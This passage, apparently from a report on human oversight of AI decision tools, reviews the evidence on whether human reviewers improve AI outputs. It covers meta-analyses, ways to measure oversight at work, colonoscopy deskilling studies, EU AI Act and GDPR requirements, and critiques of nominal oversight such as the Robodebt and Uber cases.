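| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points |

Working with the AI improved people's accuracy more on hotel reviews than on birds. But the participants failed as overseers on hotel reviews, because they and the AI together made four more errors per 100 decisions than the AI would have made alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at telling when to trust it.

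### What the experiments found on average

The same paper is the main meta-analysis on this subject. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, with 370 comparisons. To combine the comparisons, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*. By convention, a *g* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

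People working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). The comparison with the AI alone, which corresponds to the oversight effect, appears only in the supplement. Its *g* is 0.30, but the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62, so the average effect could be zero.

That average combines two opposite results:

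| People with AI, compared with | All 370 comparisons | AI better alone (249) | People better alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |

Adding people greatly improved the AI's performance where they were better than the AI, but made it worse where the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these experiments resemble review.

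Oversight only has to improve on the AI's results, even if the human would do better alone. Suppose a tool gets 10% of scans wrong, a radiologist working alone gets 4% wrong, and the radiologist reviewing the tool gets 6% wrong. The combination is worse than the radiologist alone, but her review still reduces the tool's errors by four per 100 scans. A hospital might accept this if the tool lets her get through far more scans.

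This defence works only where the person is better than the AI. Where the AI is better, a combination that falls short of the better of the two does worse than the AI alone, which means the reviewer has introduced more errors than they corrected. The AI was better in two-thirds of the comparisons in the meta-analysis. As AI systems improve, reviewers will be better than the system on fewer tasks.

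Vaccaro and colleagues' results still don't show that organisations should remove reviewers wherever the AI is more accurate. Most of the experiments scored overall accuracy, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors. An experiment with a working AI also can't measure the benefit of having someone who can take over when the AI breaks down. The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor of what would happen in any particular workplace.

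The results also depended on the type of task. When people had to decide between options or give a number, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better (*g* = 0.19). The gain for creative tasks, based on only 34 comparisons, was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two types of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work often includes routine parts that people can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then had to choose between their answers. Approving or rejecting an output is a decision, so the gain for creative work is weak evidence that review helps.

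In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their earlier analysis, which had hardly covered generative AI. They used AI agents to search for studies, select them and extract the numbers, collecting 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

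Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance on its own, so the rest can't show whether people improved on the AI's outputs. Unlike the 2024 analysis, the update found larger gains over people alone when the AI explained itself. As in the earlier experiments, explanations could have this effect just by making people defer to a more accurate AI. The automated method may also have introduced mistakes. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from another company checked another 30.

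### Measuring the effect at work

To measure the effect of its oversight, an organisation has to estimate what would have happened without its reviewers. The most direct way is to choose at random which cases they review. For example, a benefits office that uses AI to calculate small travel refunds could send a random half of them to reviewers and pay the rest as calculated. A difference in outcomes beyond what chance would produce is then the effect of review, including any harm from delay. The office would have to keep reviewers' workload at its usual level, because people who check half as many cases may check them more carefully.

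Randomly assigning some head scans to go without review would be unethical, since patients could die of errors that a radiologist would have caught. It may also be illegal where the law requires a human decision. A hospital could instead assign a second reader to randomly chosen scans, but this would measure only what the second reader adds to the usual one.

The effect of review on rare harms is hard to measure even where random assignment is acceptable. The office needs about 1,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 3%. If review halves a serious harm that would otherwise occur once in 1,000 cases, the office needs about 47,000 cases in each group to have the same chance of detecting the reduction.

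Organisations that can't train all their reviewers at once could introduce review in one department after another, in random order. Each month, the evaluator compares departments that have reviewers with those still waiting for them. This separates the effect of review from changes that affect every department, such as an update to the AI. Staggering review is easiest to justify where the AI already runs without it. Delaying a safeguard that is ready and probably prevents serious harm is much harder to defend. Cases in the same department share staff and habits, so a comparison of six departments may be too small to detect even a large effect, however many cases each one handles. Review also has to be introduced separately from the AI, because if a hospital department gets an AI tool and its reviewer on the same day, the comparison measures only their combined effect.

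In many workplaces it is simpler to save the AI's output before the reviewer sees it, along with her final decision. If the output would have taken effect unchanged without her, only her overrides can make a difference. The evaluator can therefore calculate the oversight effect by finding the correct answers for the overrides alone. For reviewer C, about 40 of the 50 overrides were right and 10 were wrong, which gives an effect of about 30. The evaluator needs a sample of approvals only to find out how many errors remain.

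The software can also record the reviewer's own judgement before it shows her the AI's output. Lee proposes using this record to count avoidable errors, meaning wrong final decisions in cases where either the reviewer's first judgement or the AI's output was right. If at least one of them was right in 97 of 100 cases, and the final decision was right in 90 of those 97, seven errors were avoidable.

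Keeping records of overrides doesn't withhold review from anyone, so it is rarely unethical. But using them to estimate the effect of review assumes that nothing else would change without the reviewer. Clerks who know that someone will check the output may enter data less carefully, and so cause some of the errors that the reviewer corrects. The records also measure corrected decisions rather than harm, and a year of overrides may include only a few that could have prevented a serious injury.

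Someone still has to establish the correct answers. If no later event reveals them, independent experts can decide a sample of cases again without seeing the AI's output or the reviewer's decision, either of which might sway them. The evaluator then checks whether review brought decisions closer to the experts' answers. Experts can make the same mistakes as the reviewer, so a decision that matches theirs may still be wrong. As with the Polish officials, the evaluator also needs to know how often two experts disagree. If the experts discover a dangerous mistake in a current case, the organisation has to correct it, even if this disrupts the study.

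A random sample of 300 cases has a 74% chance of containing no example of a harm that occurs once in 1,000 cases. The evaluator can include more high-risk cases and overrides, then weight the results to match the normal caseload. For harms too rare to sample even this way, seeded-error tests are usually the only practical option.

### When the right answer is late, missing or disputed

It can take years to learn the correct answer. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for and remove adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools help doctors find more of them, especially very small ones. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, it is unclear whether finding more small growths prevents deaths, because long-term studies are lacking. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* suggests that large studies such as ACCEPT, an international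 trial, could provide an answer.

Until such results arrive, the number of growths that doctors find is a surrogate endpoint, with the weaknesses described earlier. A hospital can report this number now and link its records to cancer registries later. By then the hospital will probably be using a different version of the AI, so the registry results will be more useful for judging the surrogate than for judging the version in use.

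Other answers never become known because the decision itself prevents anyone from finding out. Suppose a judge reviews a tool that recommends whether to detain defendants before trial. If the judge releases a defendant the tool recommended detaining, the court finds out whether he comes to his trial. If the judge detains a defendant the tool recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether he would have come. An evaluator can therefore check the overrides that release defendants but not the ones that detain them.

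Where courts assign cases to judges at random, an evaluator can learn something by comparing strict and lenient judges. In an invented example, two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants, and the tool recommends releasing 800 of each group. The lenient judge follows the tool, and 100 of the 800 miss their trial. The strict judge releases only 600 of them, and 60 miss their trial. Her 200 overrides prevented about 40 absences and detained about 160 people who would have come. Whether this is a positive oversight effect depends on how bad it is to detain someone needlessly, which the data don't measure. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, but a court can't ethically do the same with defendants it has good reason to think dangerous.

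People may also disagree about what counts as a right answer. In the earlier example, a system shortlists exactly the applicants who meet the criteria for a job, 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Suppose a reviewer adds ten women who narrowly miss the criteria. She has removed a gap of ten percentage points if fairness means shortlisting both groups at the same rate, but she has made ten errors if it means treating equally qualified applicants alike. The employer should say in advance which standard reviewers should apply. If it can't decide, an evaluator can report the oversight effect under each standard but can't combine the two results into one figure.

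Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample, as in the Cigna case, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal, and 40 of them win. If the appeal decisions are correct, at least 40 refusals were wrong, and as many as 990 may have been, because nobody checked the other 950. Appeals also provide little evidence about wrongly approved claims, because few people appeal against a decision in their favour. They can even mislead an evaluator who compares periods with and without review. If refusal letters start saying that a doctor has examined the claim, fewer people may think it worth appealing, so successful appeals may fall even if the doctor catches no errors.

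### Why reviewers need testing again

Even a good comparison describes reviewers only at the time of the study, and working with AI may change their skills. A doctor performing a colonoscopy with AI has to dismiss the tool's false marks and find the growths it misses. Finding those growths requires the same ability she would need without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether doctors lose some of that ability.

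Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres in the ACCEPT trial, which introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared how often they found at least one adenoma in the periods of about three months before and after the tool was introduced.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
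|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) after AI was introduced, so the measured benefit of AI depends on which period is used as the baseline. Someone who looked only at the period after the introduction would conclude that AI raised detection by about 3 points. Detection with AI was about 3 points lower than detection before the introduction, although this difference was not significant after adjusting for differences between the patients. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials have overestimated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their comparison groups had already grown used to it.

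The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so something else may have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis nearly doubled in the second period, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that a heavier workload could explain the result. The increase came mainly from Poland's suspension of its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen less than the number of colonoscopies analysed. But the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

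Two later studies found no loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes one, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even without the AI, and the others did not get worse. The team included developers of the AI. According to the editorial, the fall in Poland occurred especially among less experienced doctors, but Okumura's study included none.

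In the other study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors in Norway worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors. The three who had found the fewest polyps in the first phase did few of the colonoscopies in the last.

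Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group. By the usual formula, a group of that size has only about a 50% chance of revealing a change from 30% to 35%. Their intervals include a fall of roughly 5 points in either group, close to the fall in Poland. The three studies therefore don't settle whether AI erodes doctors' skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of such a loss anywhere in medicine and found only the Polish study.

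A loss of skill would matter even if reviewers kept following the same procedures. If reviewer C's catch rate fell from 80% to 60% while her false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, she would prevent 20.5 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 30.5. Her override rate would fall only from about 5% to 4%, which could equally mean that the AI had improved. A hospital should therefore repeat its tests regularly and after every major update to the AI. It should also measure how well its doctors work without the tool before installing it, because it can't collect that baseline afterwards.

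## What laws, standards and auditors accept as proof

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many AI tools used in hiring, lending, education and medicine. Whether a hospital will have to test its reviewers depends largely on how regulators read that article. Nobody has had to prove compliance yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems just before they were due to apply. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the date for AI covered by product-safety law, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028.

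### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Its first paragraph requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The requirement applies to the design, so a provider might comply even if one careless customer approves everything. But the best evidence that people can oversee a system effectively is that some of them have done so. If well-trained, unhurried radiologists can't catch a head-scan tool's errors, its design doesn't allow effective oversight. A test of typical reviewers would therefore be good evidence of compliance, although Article 14 doesn't mention one.

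Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the paragraph doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. The working group on law at the Dagstuhl seminar, whose report Langer and colleagues edited, concluded that legal criteria alone can't determine whether oversight is effective, and that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement. For example, a regulator who wants reviewers to catch 80% of errors has to justify why that rate is sufficient.

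The third paragraph requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them into the system or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The fourth lists what the system must enable reviewers to do. The evidence that they are enabled differs from the evidence that they succeed:

| Reviewers must be enabled to | Evidence that they are enabled | Evidence that they succeed |
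|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Training on its weak spots, a monitoring screen | They notice a simulated malfunction |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A briefing on automation bias | They reject wrong outputs as well as accepting right ones |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | A guide to what each score means | They draw the right conclusion from a given score |
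| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Permission to override, and a button that works | They override wrong outputs in time |
| (e) Interrupt the system safely | A stop procedure that works in a drill | They stop the system when it fails |

Clause (b) shows the difference most clearly, because a radiologist can correctly explain automation bias in a training course and still defer to the tool later that day.

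Even the middle column can be harder to check than it looks. Poland's employment advisers had the formal authority to override the system that profiled job-seekers, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An auditor who checked only for a working override button would have marked clause (d) as met.

The fifth paragraph applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, except in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. Two signatures don't prove that the reviewers checked separately. If each reviewer misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4%. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, both miss 20%, the same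 as one reviewer alone.

### What Article 26 adds

Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as law professor Anne Lauber-Rönsberg summarised it at Dagstuhl, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

Training and authority help make oversight possible, and an organisation can document both. Competence is closer to performance, so if a radiologist misses most of the errors in a fair test, her training certificate is poor evidence that she is competent to oversee the tool. "Support" also has to include practical help, such as enough time to read the scans.

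With the duties divided this way, a provider may test the design on its own volunteers and the hospital may train its staff without anyone measuring whether the hospital's radiologists catch the tool's errors on an ordinary shift.

### Taking part in a decision and improving it

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on people. An organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a person in more than a token way. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar test into statute. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful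 human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

Both tests can show that a person took part in a decision, but not that the person improved it. A doctor who signs a denial after 1.2 seconds would have trouble passing either test, but a recruiter who studies every application and has full authority could pass both while making the AI's decisions worse.

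That recruiter would fail the EDPS standard of a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. The 2025 paper that sets this standard disclaims any legal interpretation, so a court need not adopt it. But courts and regulators could use the paper's suggestion that a deployer should presume a system is making the decisions when people rely heavily on its recommendations. One of the paper's examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool.

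In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Employing someone to make the final decision is therefore not always enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

### The records that regulators and auditors want

Spain's AI supervisory agency has published detailed, non-binding guidance on Article 14 (AESIA, 2025), which predates the Omnibus. It recommends assessing what reviewers learned in training, not just whether they had it, and giving the system a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs. In one example, an AI system for insulin pumps proposes an inappropriate dose, and the doctor has to recognise the mistake and enter the right dose.

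AESIA wants the provider to build this mode and the deployer to use it before launch and in training. The guide allows it only in test environments, because a wrong output in live use could cause a real error. This restriction protects patients, but reviewers will know they are being tested and may be more careful than usual.

The guide's list of documents is less demanding than its advice. Its 32 entries include requirements documents, manuals and descriptions of the governance model. The list includes manuals that describe the forced-error function but no record of how many errors reviewers caught, so an organisation could complete it without revealing that its reviewers had failed the test.

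A more useful recommendation is that the system record both its proposal and the reviewer's final action, since an evaluator needs both to estimate the effect of oversight.

The EDPS wants regular external audits to examine how much reviewers rely on the system, whether they should judge a case before seeing its output, whether the interface supports them, and whether training and workplace culture encourage them to disagree with it. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this figure as a reason to ask questions, not as a verdict. That is right, because a low override rate means little without the system's error rate. The EDPS also calls for standard metrics of whether oversight detects and corrects errors, since auditors otherwise have no agreed way to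 score it.

Standards could eventually supply such metrics, but they are unfinished. The international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. As its title indicates, it offers guidance rather than requirements, so it can help an organisation design oversight but is a weak basis for a certificate.

The European draft, prEN 18229-3, matters more for the AI Act. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comment until 7 October 2026. According to its abstract, it contains requirements as well as guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. AESIA's guide still refers to part 1 of the series as the draft on oversight, but the title of that part in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) mentions only logging.

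Once the European Commission lists a standard of this kind in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A draft doesn't give them this protection. If the final standard requires only documents, documents may become the accepted proof of effective oversight.

### Checklists or tests

In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues discuss whether to assess human oversight with checklists or with tests of reviewers. The choice depends on whether documents should be enough proof.

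Critics sometimes underrate checklists. A regulator can apply the same list to thousands of organisations and compare the answers. An organisation can work through the list before anyone is at risk and discover, for example, that nobody has permission to stop the system. Predictable rules especially help small firms without a compliance department. Langer and colleagues warn that uncertainty about what counts as compliance could discourage such firms from using AI at all.

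A complete list of requirements for human oversight may be impossible, because there is always more to specify, such as a reviewer's qualifications, the maximum length of her shift or how often to check her work. But almost any arrangement can satisfy a short, vague list, and an organisation can explain afterwards why its arrangement was the best available.

Tests avoid this problem because they measure whether oversight achieves its purpose. They can also show which of two screens or training courses helps reviewers more. But they require expertise, and the results may not apply to another hospital or to new staff. It may take several studies to reach reliable conclusions about a design.

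Cost is a serious objection to making every small firm design its own experiment, but a weaker objection to testing itself. Under AESIA's division of labour, the provider builds the forced-error mode once and each customer runs it. Providers could also supply checked test cases and pool the results from many small customers, although pooled results wouldn't show which customers' reviewers were failing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus simplifies documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies. That is welcome, but it doesn't reduce the cost of finding out whether reviewers catch errors.

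Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and tests, for instance by adding a test when a checklist's result is unclear. But a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong. A hospital with trained radiologists, a stop button and complete records would never trigger a test, even if its radiologists missed most of the AI's errors. It would be better to use the checklist to reject arrangements that can't work, and then test those that pass. The size of the test could depend on the risk, in line with Article 14's requirement that oversight measures suit the risk. For lower-risk uses within the high-risk category, regulators might test only a random sample of deployers.

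### An evidence file for a hiring tool

Suppose a company receives 4,000 applications a year. An AI tool recommends whether to interview or reject each applicant, and a recruiter must confirm the recommendation. The company can't find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so it defines a correct recommendation as one that follows its written criteria. Its evidence file might contain results like the following, which are invented for this example.

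| Part of the file | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Checked training, authority, instructions and working time | All in order on paper |
| Forced-error test | Gave recruiters 300 old applications, 60 of them with wrong recommendations | They caught 42 of the 60 and rejected 12 of the 240 right ones |
| Blind check | Had two experienced managers judge 500 random applications without seeing the tool's recommendations | The tool was wrong in about 10% of cases |
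| Log | Compared the tool's recommendations with recruiters' decisions | Recruiters overrode 160 of 4,000 recommendations (4%) |
| Check of overrides | Had the managers judge all 160 without seeing either decision | 100 were justified and 60 were not |

The checklist and the test look good. Recruiters caught 70% of the planted errors (95% interval about 57% to 80%), and their false-alarm rate was 5%. At those rates, they would override about 11.5% of recommendations in their daily work, but they override only 4%.

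In the check of overrides, recruiters corrected 100 of the tool's errors a year out of about 400, an everyday catch rate of about 25%. They also turned 60 right recommendations into wrong decisions, so their review prevents a net 40 errors a year. This is better than no review, but much worse than the test suggested.

Recruiters object less often in daily work than in the test, both when the tool is right and when it is wrong, so part of the difference is a higher threshold for objecting. But their sensitivity, d′, also falls, from about 2.2 in the test to 1.5 in daily work. If the time stamps show that they spent four minutes per application in the test and one minute in daily work, the company should first give them more time and then repeat the measurements.

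At four minutes per judgement, the test and the two checks take about 100 hours a year. A company with 4,000 applicants can spare that time, but a firm that hires two people a year probably can't and will need test cases and pooled results from its provider.

The file also needs evidence about discrimination, such as whether an analyst notices a planted gap in interview rates between groups. The company shouldn't assume that recruiters will correct unfairness themselves. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, in which participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put company interests ahead of fairness.

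Finally, the company has to define what "stop" means for a hiring tool, since there is no obvious equivalent of a car pulling over. A sensible procedure would be to hold all rejection letters while recruiters read the applications without the tool.

### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

The policy scholar Ben Green objects to relying on oversight rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because they promise a safeguard that doesn't work.

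Between 2016 and 2019, Robodebt, an Australian system for recovering welfare payments, compared people's reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. The system had human oversight on paper throughout, because staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. But EDPS reports that many staff processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

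Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify why the algorithm is appropriate and show evidence that the proposed oversight can work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

Green's proposal doesn't assume that oversight always fails, so evidence that people can sometimes oversee algorithms well doesn't refute it. In Allegheny County, for example, hotline staff were less likely to follow the child-welfare tool when its score was wrong. An agency with reviewers as good as these could present the evidence and go ahead.

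A more practical objection is that nobody can fully test oversight before a system is in use, because reviewers behave differently in a test and some failures appear only in real use. Agencies could run a small, reversible pilot, but it would expose some people to the risk before there is evidence that the oversight works. For systems already in use, removing weak reviewers could also leave people with less protection while the debate continues. This is a good reason to keep the reviewers, but not to cite their presence as proof that the system is safe.

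Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which EDPS summarises, is to design oversight on the assumption that reviewers may be biased or mistaken. Organisations would justify their use of the system, rotate oversight roles, involve several people in decisions, publish the results of tests of oversight, and answer to courts. Green also wants public justification and evidence. The main difference is that Green would withhold approval until there is evidence, whereas Laux offers a structure for making oversight more trustworthy. Neither approach is a complete remedy, and EDPS warns that institutionalised distrust may fail where the organisation's own norms are biased.

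The EDPS largely shares Green's concern. It recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, and says governments should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights instead of relying on reviewers to correct them. If a tool for reading applicants' emotions has no sound scientific basis, a recruiter can't fix that by rejecting its bad results.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

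Nominal oversight can also harm the reviewer by making her what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The reviewer takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. American safety investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, and that Uber hadn't adequately ensured that its drivers kept watch. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but Uber had given her a task that people predictably fail at.

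A log of signatures can create the same problem in an office. It records who approved a wrongful rejection, but not that the recruiter had one minute to read the application or that her manager discouraged overrides. The EDPS recommends that investigators look for causes in the whole system, including its design, procedures and workload. The hiring company's file would help them do this. If it shows that recruiters with a minute per application catch a quarter of the tool's errors, managers who leave the workload unchanged can't reasonably put all the blame on the recruiter who misses the next error.
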